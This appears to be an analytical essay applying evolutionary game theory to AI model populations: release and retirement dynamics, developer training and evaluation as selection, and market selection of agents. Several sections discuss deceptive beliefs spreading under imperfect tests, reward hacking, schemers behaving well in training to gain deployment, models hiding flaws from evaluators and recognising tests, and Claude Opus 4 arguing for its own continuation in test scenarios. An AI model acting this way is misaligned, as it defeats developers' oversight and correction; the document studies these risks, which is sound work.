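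Predictions that a strategy will disappear are safest when it loses by a wide margin, but even these depend on the dynamics. In *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011) prove that, in some games, a broad class of rules fails to eliminate strategies that always do worse than another. Under the replicator-mutator equation, a modeller can compare the winner's relative advantage with the rate at which fine-tuning turns winners into losers. In a population of benevolent and deceptive agents, fine-tuning would have to turn more than 13.7% of benevolent agents deceptive per generation to eliminate the benevolent ones, about sixteen times the rate that lets neutral agents replace them. At a rate of 0.5%, only 3.5% of the agents would be deceptive.

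## Release, replacement and retirement

In the replicator equation, each type's share of the population changes gradually, whereas companies replace the models they host on dates they choose. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT, which then had about 700 million weekly users. It withdrew eight older models the same day, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for most users. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, quotes OpenAI's notice that old conversations would open in the closest GPT-5 equivalent. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record another such switch in March 2026, when conversations that had used GPT-5.1 moved automatically to newer models.

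### Updates too large to count as invasions

The ESS conditions concern a small group of newcomers, but an update to a popular model changes many agents at once. Suppose a hare in the stag hunt is worth 3 instead of 1. If a share x of the population hunts stag, a stag hunter still expects 4x (4 with a partner, 0 alone), while a hare hunter gets 3, so the two strategies do equally well at x = ¾. Hunting hare is therefore an ESS with an invasion barrier of ¾.

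Suppose everyone hunts hare, and one provider runs 80% of the agents. If it releases an update that makes its agents hunt stag, they earn 3.2 on average against 3 for the rest, and the remaining agents gain by copying them. A provider with 60% can't do this alone, because its updated agents earn only 2.4. If two other providers run 20% each, one of them can complete the change by making the same update, but it must do so before imitation reduces the stag hunters from 60% to 55% of the population. At 55%, another 20% would only bring them to 75%, where hunting stag and hunting hare earn the same.

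Cooperation is easier to break than to build in this game. If everyone hunts stag, a provider with 30% of the agents can end cooperation by switching them to hare, because the remaining stag hunters then earn 2.8, less than hare hunters earn. Rolling back the update restores cooperation only if the other agents that have switched by then make up less than 25% of the whole population. Providers sometimes reverse an update within days. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 after four days because the model had become too agreeable, and an o4-mini update that June after less than a week.

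A cautious provider might first try the new version on 1% of all agents, which would make stag hunters rare again. They would earn 0.04 on average, and the provider would probably drop an update that would have succeeded if released to 80% of agents.

In some games, the size of a release doesn't change the long-run outcome. Defectors win the one-shot prisoner's dilemma from any mix of the two types, and the Hawk-Dove game returns to the same balance. Size matters when the game has a barrier and the update changes the strategy. An update may leave the strategy unchanged. Zúñiga Bolívar reports almost identical results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 in populations that start with equal numbers of each attitude. In *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language models, both GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to choose stag, so moving a whole market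 from one to the other might leave its agents choosing hare.

Language-model populations do have barriers of this kind. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), agents settled on a shared name for something, and researchers then added a committed minority that always used a different name. The whole population adopted the minority's name once the minority reached a critical size, but stayed mixed below that size. The critical size depended on the names, and populations of Llama 3.1 70B abandoned the weaker name even without committed agents. *Indirect tipping* (2026) studied populations of up to 10,000 agents and found that as populations grew, chance mattered less and the critical size approached the value calculated for an infinite population.

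These experiments are about agreeing on a name, so we can't use them to estimate the barrier for a real market. But a committed minority is a good model of a provider's agents, which keep their strategy until the next update however badly it performs. If the provider with 60% refuses to go back to hare, the population can stay mixed for as long as that provider's customers accept the losses.

### Retirement as a death rate

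Retirement breaks the assumption that every type dies at the same rate. If each type has its own removal rate dᵢ, the replicator equation becomes

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ[(fᵢ − dᵢ) − (f̄ − d̄)],

where f̄ and d̄ are population averages. A type's share grows if its births minus its removals exceed the average.

Melbinger, Cremer and Frey (2010), in *Evolutionary game theory in growing populations*, give each type its own multiplier on the death rate, then set the multipliers equal to recover the standard equation. Huang, Hauert and Traulsen (2015), in *Stochastic evolutionary games in dynamic populations*, describe a version in which payoffs are birth rates and everyone has the same death rate. In that version, larger populations evolve faster but pass through the same mixes of types and reach the same final mix.

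The type with the higher payoff can lose share if its agents are removed faster. Suppose agents of type A do their work better than agents of type B, so their owners add copies at 12% a month, against 8% for B. But A runs on a hosted model whose versions last ten months on average, so A loses about 10% of its agents a month. B runs on downloaded weights and loses only 2%. A therefore grows by about 2% a month and B by 6%. If they start with equal shares, B has 72% of the population after two years.

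This example assumes that owners who lose an agent don't replace it, which is often wrong. When OpenAI retires a model in ChatGPT, it moves the conversations to a successor, so retirement can resemble mutation more than death. Suppose that all owners replace their retired agents. A share m of A's owners get a successor with the same strategy, and the rest end up with B. B's owners always stay with B. While A is rare, it gains 12% a month from copying and loses 10% × (1 − m) to retirement, while the population grows by about 8%. Its share grows only if m is above 60%. If m is 100%, retirement has no effect on the strategy's share, even though every version of the model disappears.

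### What gets a model retired

Recent withdrawals show how varied the timing and reasons are:

| Model | Withdrawal | Notice | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | August 7, 2025 | None | A single system to replace the menu of models |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, again | February 13, 2026 | 15 days | Little use, and improved successors |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 12, 2026 | Hours | Government order |
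| Claude Opus 4 | June 15, 2026 | 62 days | Capacity for new models |

The first withdrawal of GPT-4o lasted only days. After users complained, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on August 8 to bring it back, and by August 12 all paying users could select it again. OpenAI (2026) announced the second withdrawal on January 29, but GPT-4o didn't disappear everywhere at once. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gave business and education customers until April 3 to stop using it in their custom assistants. Software developers could still reach it through OpenAI's programming interface (API), where OpenAI plans to shut it down on January 14, 2027. A modeller who wants a single removal date for GPT-4o would therefore have to specify a group of users.

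Retiring a model can remove all its descendants. When OpenAI retires a base model from its API, the versions fine-tuned from it shut down too, even if one of them is a customer's agent that leads its market. No single company can shut down a whole lineage this way when the weights are open.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives the company's retirement schedule and promises at least 60 days' notice. Counting from the date in each version's name, Claude Opus 4.1 lasted 12 months and Claude Haiku 3 lasted 25. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to the number served. Each release therefore adds pressure to retire older models, much as every birth in the Moran process causes a death, except that the provider doesn't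 choose at random which model to retire.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o a second time partly because few people used it. Removing rare types can change the outcome of a game. In the Hawk-Dove game, a strategy that becomes rare normally recovers. But if a provider withdraws any type that falls below 1% of the population, a temporary shock that pushes Doves below that threshold eliminates them before they can recover.

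A trait can also spread because it delays retirement, even if it doesn't help an agent get copied. GPT-4o stayed available six months longer partly because some users preferred its warmth and conversational style. Models might also resist retirement themselves. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4, in fictional test scenarios, argued for its continued existence and turned to misaligned behaviour when it had no other option. Anthropic still retired the model on the announced date, so there is no sign that this behaviour helped it in practice.

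### Extinct models can return

In the Moran process without mutation, a type that dies out cannot return. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, and hopes to make past models available again. A retired Claude model therefore has a population share of zero but could return unchanged, in whatever numbers Anthropic chose to run. Some training methods also archive past players and reintroduce them. In these cases, a calculated fixation probability applies only until an archived type is reintroduced.

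Whether a returning model spreads depends on the population it returns to, so a modeller has to repeat the invasion analysis with the current residents. The result also depends on how large a share of the population the model has when it returns. GPT-4o was the default for most users before August 2025 and came back as an option for paying users. A stag-hunting model that returned in this way to a population that had switched to hunting hare would probably start below the invasion barrier and die out again.

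The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is the clearest case of a type disappearing and returning. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control order on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using either model. It could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both for everyone, three days after releasing them. Its other models stayed available. In the equation, dᵢ was very large for two types for a few hours and unchanged for the others.

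The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If so, the order removed Fable 5 for something its competitors could also do. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

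Anthropic restored Fable 5 with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Requests that it blocks go to Claude Opus 4.8, and it flags more harmless programming tasks than were flagged before. For an agent that writes code, the restored service is a new configuration even if the weights are identical, so a researcher would have to test whether the agent still plays the same strategy.

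### Early successors count for more

If two types leave successors at different ages, counting successors can put the wrong one first. Demographers handle this with the Euler-Lotka equation,

Σ e^(−ra) l(a) b(a) = 1,

where the sum runs over all ages a. Here l(a) is the chance that a model is still in service at age a, b(a) is the number of successors it has at that age, and r is the resulting growth rate of the lineage. A successor could be a new version or a copy that another customer sets up.

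Suppose each model in one lineage has three successors after 12 months, and each model in another has two after 6 months. If every model survives long enough to have them, the equation gives:

- three after 12 months: 3e^(−12r) = 1, so r = (log 3)/12 ≈ 0.092 a month
- two after 6 months: 2e^(−6r) = 1, so r = (log 2)/6 ≈ 0.116 a month

The second lineage grows faster because its successors have their own successors within the year, so each agent leads to four agents after a year, compared with three in the first lineage. If both lineages start with equal shares, the second makes up 81% of their total population after five years. The first lineage could keep up if each agent had its three successors after nine and a half months instead of a year.

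Retirement enters the model through l(a). A constant monthly risk of retirement that is the same for both lineages lowers their growth rates equally and so cancels out of the shares. Retirement at a fixed age doesn't generally cancel, but it may slow growth less than you would expect from the number of copies lost. Suppose customers copy an agent configuration once a month from its seventh month to its eighteenth. If its provider retires it right after the twelfth month, it leaves six copies instead of twelve, but its growth rate falls only from 0.221 to 0.194 a month. The six lost copies would have come late, when the earlier ones were already multiplying.

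The time between model releases is now often much shorter than the time a model stays in service. endoflife.date, a website that tracks product lifecycles, gives release dates of September 29, 2026 for GPT-6.1 Sol and November 17 for GPT-6.2 Sol, seven weeks apart. Anthropic says it has historically deprecated most models about a year after release. A developer that releases this quickly can have several generations in service at once, so a model often has successors before it is retired.

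The timing can even change which strategy is stable. John and Müller (2022), in *Age structure, replicator equation, and the prisoner's dilemma*, study two types that would grow equally fast without the game, while the game changes their birth rates slightly. They derive a modified replicator equation,

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(g₁/A₁ − g₂/A₂),

where x is the share of type 1, g₁ and g₂ are the effects of the game on each type, and A₁ and A₂ are the average ages at which the types reproduce. (The equation measures time in units that absorb the small size of the effects.)

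Dividing by age accounts for the same compounding. A lineage with two successors after 6 months and a lineage with four after 12 months both grow at 0.116 a month. If a game payoff gives each of them 10% more successors, the first lineage's growth rate rises to 0.131 and the second's to only 0.123, because the first gets the increase twice a year.

In John and Müller's prisoner's dilemma, cooperators incur a cost c, and everyone receives b times the fraction of cooperators in the population. A population of cooperators resists defectors if defectors take more than b/(b − c) times as long to reproduce, which is 1.5 times as long when b = 3 and c = 1. With those values, cooperation is stable if cooperators have successors after 6 months and defectors after 12. A few cooperators still can't invade a population of defectors, because cooperators spread only when they make up more than two thirds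 of the population. A provider with 70% of the agents could pass that threshold with a single update that made all of its agents cooperate.

There is no obvious reason why cooperative agents should have the shorter release cycle, and if defectors had it, cooperation would do even worse than in the standard equation. The result also assumes that payoff effects are small, which lets each type settle into a stable mix of ages. When that mix is changing, a modeller needs something like the larger system of equations in *Towards a replicator dynamics model of age structured populations* (Argasinski and Broom, 2013), which tracks strategies and age classes together.

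### Growing numbers behind a shrinking share

The replicator equation tracks each strategy's share of the population, which can fall even while the number of agents using that strategy rises. Suppose the total number of agents grows at 10% a month, and the number of deceptive agents grows at 6%. If deceptive agents start as 10% of the population, they are about 6% after a year, but there are twice as many of them. The share is enough to tell whether deception is losing to other strategies, but estimating how many people will meet a deceptive agent also requires the total number of agents.

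When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for the second time, for example, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. If ChatGPT had even half as many daily users as the 700 million weekly users it had in August 2025, 0.1% was about 350,000 people. The percentage is also a poor measure of how much people liked the model, because only paying users could select it after OpenAI restored it, and nobody got it by default.

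Growth can also carry a strategy over a barrier without converting anyone. In the stag hunt with a barrier of three quarters, if a provider adds more than 3,000 new stag hunters to a population with 1,000 hare hunters, the hare hunters can end up in a losing minority even if none of them changes strategy. But growth alone doesn't remove the barrier. *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016) finds that in a coordination game, selection in a growing population still works against newcomers when they are few and for them when they are many.

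When a strategy affects how fast the whole population grows, a model has to track both the strategy's share and the population's size. Melbinger and colleagues simulated many small populations playing a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperators speed up everyone's growth. Defectors had the advantage within each population, but the overall share of cooperators rose for a while. This could happen with two platforms that start with four agents each. One has three cooperators and grows to 40 agents, including 28 cooperators. The other has one cooperator and grows to 10 agents, including two cooperators. The share of cooperators falls on both platforms, from 75% to 70% and from 25% to 20%, but the overall share rises from 50% to 60% because the platform with more cooperators grows more.

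The effect is temporary, since defectors eventually take over every population. It also depends on chance differences between small founding groups. With the values in Melbinger and colleagues' main example, their approximate formula gives an upper limit of about 33 founders, far fewer than the number of instances that a large provider starts on release day.

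## Selection by developers

Before a provider releases or retires a model, its developer has already chosen among many behaviours and candidate models. In training, the developer rewards some behaviours and makes them more common. It then tests the resulting candidates and rejects some of them. Later it decides which released model to build the next one on. A type of agent has to get through all three stages to leave successors, so its fitness is a product:

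w = (training success) × (chance of passing evaluation) × (successors per released model).

Suppose training produces 1.2 candidates of type A for every one it started with, and half of them pass evaluation. For type B, training produces one candidate for every one it started with, but 90% pass. If released models of both types have equally many successors, A scores 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 and B scores 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.9. If the two types start with equal shares, B makes up 88% of the total after five generations. To keep up, A would need 1.5 times as many successors per released model as B.

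The pass rate has to be calculated among the candidates that reach evaluation, rather than averaged over training runs. Suppose half of A's training runs produce 1.8 candidates each by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and all of these candidates fail evaluation. The other half produce 0.6 candidates each, which all pass. The averages over runs are still 1.2 candidates and a 50% pass rate, but A's fitness is only 0.3 because the runs that produce the most candidates are the ones whose candidates fail.

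Payoffs in a game are at most one input to this product. In the three-persona matrix, benevolent agents earn about 3% more than neutral ones when all three types are equally common. If neutral agents were 4% more likely to pass evaluation, they would have the higher fitness in that population.

### Reward as fitness

Much of the first stage now consists of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, gets a score called a reward for each attempt, and is adjusted to make high-scoring responses more likely. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for these adjustments that looks like the replicator equation with added noise, except that an advantage based on rewards replaces fitness. Unlike in the replicator equation, reinforcing one response also changes the probability of others, so a response can become more likely because a different one was rewarded.

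Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation applies to this process too. They treat a model's possible responses as the population. If ω is the factor by which a training step changes a response's probability, and s is how strongly the response shows some trait, then the average level T of the trait changes by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ωΔs).

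The second term is zero for any trait visible in the response itself, because whether an answer is flattering doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote it. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 30% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones flatter the user, so 25% of all answers are flattering. A training step that raises the share of correct answers to 60% raises flattery to 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 20% = 26%, although the reward depends only on correctness. Soubki and colleagues call this effect "trait hitchhiking".

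The researchers tested the equation on a small Qwen model that answered arithmetic questions accompanied by a user's hint. The hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run, and only correct answers earned a reward. The trait was how far a wrong hint pulled the model's answer toward it. Over 100 training steps, the summed covariances closely matched the directly measured change in this trait. Since the calculation uses the model's probabilities after each step, it can account for the change only after it has happened.

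Selection also cannot favour a behaviour that never appears during training, however much reward it would have earned. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a model that has to open chests, usually with a key but sometimes by switching to a hammer when the key fails. When the switch was rare, training kept rewarding the key and reduced the hammer's already small probability by between a quarter and a half. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* likewise describes "rich-get-richer dynamics" that depend on the model's state when reinforcement learning begins.

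### Why unmeasured traits change

Animal and plant breeders have long had a formula for how much a trait responds to selection, the breeder's equation:

R = h²S.

In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, S is the difference between the chosen parents' average and the whole population's average. The heritability h² is the fraction of that difference that their offspring inherit, and R is the resulting change in the population average. The equation follows from the Price equation if inheritance is linear and unbiased.

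Suppose a developer's candidate models average 60 points on a coding test, and the developer builds the next generation from a group that averages 70. If heritability (h²) is 0.36, the next generation averages 63.6 before any further improvement. Even exact copies of the chosen models would probably average below 70 on a new test, because top scores are partly luck.

Selection on one trait, X, also changes any trait Y that tends to be inherited with it. The correlated response is

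CR = i h_X h_Y r σ_Y,

where i is S divided by the standard deviation of X, h_X and h_Y are the square roots of the two heritabilities, r is the correlation between the heritable parts of the two traits, and σ_Y is the standard deviation of Y. Say the test scores have a standard deviation of 10, so that i = 1, and h_X = 0.6. Flattery has a standard deviation of 20 points, h_Y = 0.5 and r = 0.5. Flattery then rises by 1 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 20 = 3 points in one generation, whether or not anybody measures it. Darwin, whom Soubki and colleagues quote, warned that a breeder who keeps selecting one peculiarity "will almost certainly modify unintentionally other parts of the structure".

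If r is zero, selection produces no correlated response, so any change in the unmeasured trait must have another cause. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) measured such a case. It tested training methods that select examples by a score on models with known kinds of misbehaviour. For most combinations of method and model, the probability of misbehaviour varied by less than 10 percentage points across the range of scores. Training without selection changed the models' behaviour about as much as training with it, or more, and in one test it reduced reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) by 22%. The paper attributes most of the effect to the process that labelled the examples, which the Price equation would class as transmission bias. Where misbehaviour did vary with the score, the prediction from selection held.

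### A simulation of evolving values

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) models what happens over many generations when developers select on an imperfect test. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs. Each belief has an alignment signal, which is its effect on the test score, and a true value, which is its effect on the world. A belief with a positive signal and a negative value counts as deceptive. Models with higher test scores have more offspring, and true value has no effect on reproduction. Eicher ran about 50 simulations for each setting, in five levels of increasing complexity.

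In the model's simplest level, signal and value follow a bell curve with correlation ρ, and offspring copy their parents exactly. The initial share of deceptive beliefs is then ¼ − arcsin(ρ)/2π, which is 25% when ρ = 0, 10% when ρ = 0.8 and zero when ρ = 1. Final test scores were about 0.4 whatever the correlation, so they did not indicate true value, which ended at −0.03 with no correlation and 0.40 with perfect correlation. Deceptive beliefs rose to 35% in the first case and were absent in the second. The correlated response predicts these results, because the expected true value of a belief here is ρ times its signal.

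Changing how strongly the test affected reproduction made much less difference. The final share of deceptive beliefs stayed between 19% and 21% across the whole range of selection strengths.

Eicher then drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, 32% of the final population's beliefs were deceptive. Some of that increase may come from counting neutral-cluster beliefs as deceptive, because that cluster has an average value of only 0.1 and some of its beliefs meet the definition. Adding mutation, which replaced some inherited beliefs with random ones, raised the final test score under strong selection from 0.70 to 0.96, but true value did not improve with it. In the runs with mutation, true value fell slightly as selection grew stronger, from −0.058 to −0.083.

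In the last level, the evaluators could change too. Tests that adapted to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value by 0.060 when used alone. Gradually raising the correlation between signal and value cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but lowered test scores by 0.101. Combining both changes with mutation cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value by 0.122, with no significant effect on test scores. Eicher concludes that the three work together but didn't test them in pairs, so one pair might do as well. Eicher also assumes that evaluators get better at recognising true value, which is the hard part in practice.

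### The behavioral selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, consider models that can plan to pass a test, which Eicher's simulated models can't. Their unit of selection is a cognitive pattern, a computation inside an AI that influences what it does. Patterns gain influence when the behaviour they cause gets them selected. A motivation is a pattern that favours whatever actions are predicted to lead to some outcome, such as passing a test.

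They draw the process as a causal graph. For a coding agent, it runs roughly as follows:

actions → tests passed and approval from a scoring model → reward → influence in deployment → long-run consequences.

To estimate a motivation's fitness, you work out which actions it would choose and then follow the arrows to see how much those actions increase its influence in deployment. A motivation to make the reward recorded in a log file as high as possible is fit if the agent can only raise that number by passing tests. If the agent can edit the log without changing the reward used in training, the motivation gains nothing from doing so. Three classes of motivation come out as maximally fit in the basic graph:

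- Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment itself or something just before it in the graph, such as reward.
- Schemers want a consequence of being deployed. An AI with almost any long-term goal could behave well in training because deployment would give it the power to pursue that goal.
- Kludges are mixtures of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the scoring model, that together produce the behaviour with the highest reward.

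The developer's intended motivation is usually not on this list. For example, if some test cases contain errors, an agent that passes every test, including the faulty ones, scores higher than one that writes the code its users want.

All three classes behave alike in training, so they can't be distinguished by fitness. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore add a prior, which covers everything other than selection that makes a motivation more likely, such as what the model learned from human text or how simple the motivation is to represent. The prior can outweigh fitness for a long time. If one motivation starts a thousand times rarer than another and gains 20% on it in each round of selection, it takes 38 rounds to catch up.

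Developer iteration changes which motivations are fittest. A developer can offer a model high reward for harmful behaviour, which Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test. A reward-seeker takes the offer and reveals its motivation, while a schemer that recognises the test declines. In the example that opened this section, A could be a reward-seeker that loses to the intended motivation B because half its candidates fail evaluation. A schemer with A's training success of 1.2 and B's pass rate would have a fitness of 1.08, higher than either. B would be fitter than the schemer only if evaluation caught more than 25% of schemers. Real schemers might be less fit, because they could misjudge when they are being tested or give up some influence in deployment to pursue their goals in another way.

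Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their single graph fits poorly if each training step depends heavily on the ones before. For example, an AI punished early for a crude form of cheating might never try a subtler form that would have been rewarded. Mallen later conceded a larger omission, the effect of an AI's own reflection and deliberation, which might be the main cause of its motivations. Mallen also expects AI systems to influence one another's motivations during deployment, much as people do through culture. The model is therefore more useful for identifying which motivations a training process favours than for predicting which one an AI will end up with.

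### Varied training and general strategies

Mallen and Shlegeris expect kludges to perform poorly in unfamiliar training environments, because each narrow motive works only where it developed. *Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, proposes the related hypothesis that more varied training makes a model more likely to become a reward-seeker, because seeking reward can work across environments.

A simplified example shows why training in more environments can favor a general strategy over local tricks. Suppose a developer can run 1,000 training updates, divided equally among its environments. Each update strengthens a trick that works only in that environment by 2% and a general strategy that works in all of them by 1%. The general strategy starts at one-thousandth the strength of each trick. With four environments, each trick gets 250 updates and ends up about seven times as strong as the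 general strategy. With ten environments, each trick gets 100 updates, and the general strategy ends up about three times as strong as each trick.

*Physics of RL* studies this with a toy model that divides an AI model's attempts into those that reason about the reward and those that don't, and lets the AI model improve at both. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win by scoring better from the start or by improving faster. With more environments, it also benefits if what the AI model learns in one carries over to others. The rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more environments it needs, but in the cases the post examines, it always wins if the environments are varied enough. This result assumes that training continues until nothing changes. In the calculation above, the general strategy can grow only about 21,000-fold, so one that started a million times weaker would never catch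 up.

The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that getting better at doing a task directly does not improve attempts that reason about reward. The argument also applies to any general strategy. For example, reading instructions carefully also helps in many environments, so varied training could favour that instead of reasoning about reward.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, aims to measure such pressures in real training runs. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The researchers verified it on different models and training pipelines.

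Evidence on whether reinforcement learning makes real models seek reward is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The two models differ in too many ways to tell whether variety explains the different results.

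### What developers can correct

Developers have more control over side effects than breeders do. They can return to an earlier set of weights, test for traits that don't affect the reward and fine-tune a model to remove a fault. In the flattery example, fine-tuning that removed 3 points per generation would cancel the correlated response. Developers can also influence which behaviours a model tries. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that this influence matters because the reward applies only to what the model explores. Mallen and Shlegeris describe changing the training instructions to ask for the behaviour that is actually rewarded, so that an agent can earn a high reward without learning to disobey.

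These are good reasons to doubt that unwanted traits will spread unchecked when their effects are easy to see. They are weaker for traits that affect how a model behaves in tests. Suppose 80% of candidates have an obvious flaw and pass evaluation 5% of the time, 10% are sound and pass 90% of the time, and 10% hide a flaw during evaluation and also pass 90% of the time. Among released models, 18% have the obvious flaw, 41% are sound and 41% have the hidden flaw. The evaluation screens out most models with the obvious flaw, but it also makes the hidden flaw about four times as common as it was among the candidates.

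Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help much, and developers who repeatedly adjust training until a model passes may teach it to recognise tests. Mallen and Shlegeris think this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They see more promise in methods that examine a model's internal computations, because a model has little deliberate control over them, though such methods may not yet be reliable enough to shape motivations. If such an inspection caught half of the candidates with the hidden flaw and wrongly rejected none of the others, the share of released models with the flaw would fall from 41% to 26%.

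## Selection by users and markets

After a release, customers decide which agents stay in use. They keep an agent or drop it, recommend it to others and run as many instances as they find worth paying for. Research on this process often treats three quantities as one and calls it fitness: the payoff an agent earns in a game, the satisfaction of its user, and the number of copies that people run. Suppose three agents negotiate purchases for their users:

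| Agent | Average saving per deal | Users' rating out of 5 | Instances running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | $12 | 3.9 | 200 |
| Friendly | $10 | 4.6 | 300 |
| Cheap | $8 | 4.0 | 900 |

The tough agent has the highest payoff, but its users rate it below the friendly one because they see its rude messages and not what another agent would have saved them. The cheap agent costs so little to run that customers also use it on deals too small for the others. An evolutionary model of agents that are running needs to predict how the last column grows, and the first two columns matter only as far as they affect that growth.

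### A market with bankruptcies

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues tested what spreads under selection by profit. Each run had 20 agents based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote.

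When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and a new agent replaced it. The researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude write a variation of its prompt for the new agent. They never told the agents about the payments or gave them feedback, so no agent could adapt on purpose.

A control condition had no payments at all. In each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other random agents. The averages over ten runs of each condition were:

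| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per problem, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

At first, an average agent in either market lost a little over 200 units a round, enough to bankrupt it in five rounds. An agent that pays fines breaks even at 80% accuracy, and by the end the average one was well above that. In the token market, the average agent was still losing 60 units a round at the end, so selection was still under way.

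The rise in accuracy in the control condition was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but it is too large to ignore. Claude may tend to write more elaborate prompts when asked for a variation, and elaborate prompts may produce more careful answers, which would be a mutation bias. Compared with the first round, accuracy rose by 57 points under fines and fell by 27 points under token charges. Compared with the last round of the control, it was 27 points higher under fines and 57 points lower under token charges.

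The control is a fair comparison for the token market, because about two agents a round went bankrupt in both. Selection against accuracy was therefore probably about twice as strong as the raw fall in accuracy suggests. Fines bankrupted fewer than one agent a round, so rewriting had fewer chances to raise accuracy, and the effect of selection in that market is probably between 27 and 57 points.

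In the token market, charging for tokens lowered accuracy as a correlated response, because accuracy depends on token use. The market did not specifically reward wrong answers. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, so differences in token use account for about two thirds of the variation in accuracy. The correlation was nearly as strong in the control, at 0.78, so selection didn't create it. The researchers had turned off the model's separate reasoning mode, so an agent that wanted to multiply large numbers step by step had to write the steps in its answer and pay for them. Prompts that evolved under token charges included "Silence is mandatory", while those that evolved under fines included "Double-check your calculations".

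In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder. The twenty agents in such a run are poor evidence of twenty separate successes, so the paper rightly treats each run as one observation. The paper covers only one model and one kind of task. The agents also don't play a game, since no agent's answer affects another's earnings. And the token market keeps paying 100 units for answers that are nearly always wrong, while few customers would keep paying if they checked the answers.

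### Copying a better-off user

Agents do affect one another's payoffs in the study of 512 simulated users by Willis and colleagues. Each user has one assistant, which runs on a Claude, Gemini or GPT model and has either a collective or a selfish attitude, so there are six configurations. The assistants play repeated games in groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compares results with another user picked at random, and copies that user's model and attitude with probability

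1/(1 + e^(−β(πⱼ − πᵢ))),

where πᵢ is the user's own payoff and πⱼ the other's, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The strategy itself doesn't pass on. The copier's assistant draws a new one from the 512 programs that the model wrote for that attitude.

Willis and colleagues set β, the strength of selection, to 1. At that value, users copy somebody with an equal payoff half the time, and somebody whose payoff is higher by a tenth of the payoff scale 52% of the time. Even a user with the highest possible payoff would copy one with the lowest 27% of the time. Selection is therefore weak in any one comparison, but the simulation runs for 2,000 generations. Willis and colleagues also chose the mutation rate, which gives a user's model and attitude each a 0.25% chance of changing at random in each generation.

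In the public goods game, players can contribute to a fund that doubles the money and splits it equally. In the collective risk game, half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster. In the common pool game, players harvest a shared resource that regrows. The table shows the share of users with the collective attitude at the end, and the group's total payoff on a scale from the worst (0%) to the best possible (100%).

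| Game | Groups of 4: collective users | Groups of 4: total payoff | Groups of 64: collective users | Groups of 64: total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups help in two of the games because some groups of four consist entirely of collective users, who then do very well. A simpler reason also applies in the public goods game, where a player who contributes loses almost twice as much in a group of 64 as in a group of 4. The fund always doubles contributions, so a player who contributes 1 unit gets half of it back in the smaller group but only 1/32 in the larger one.

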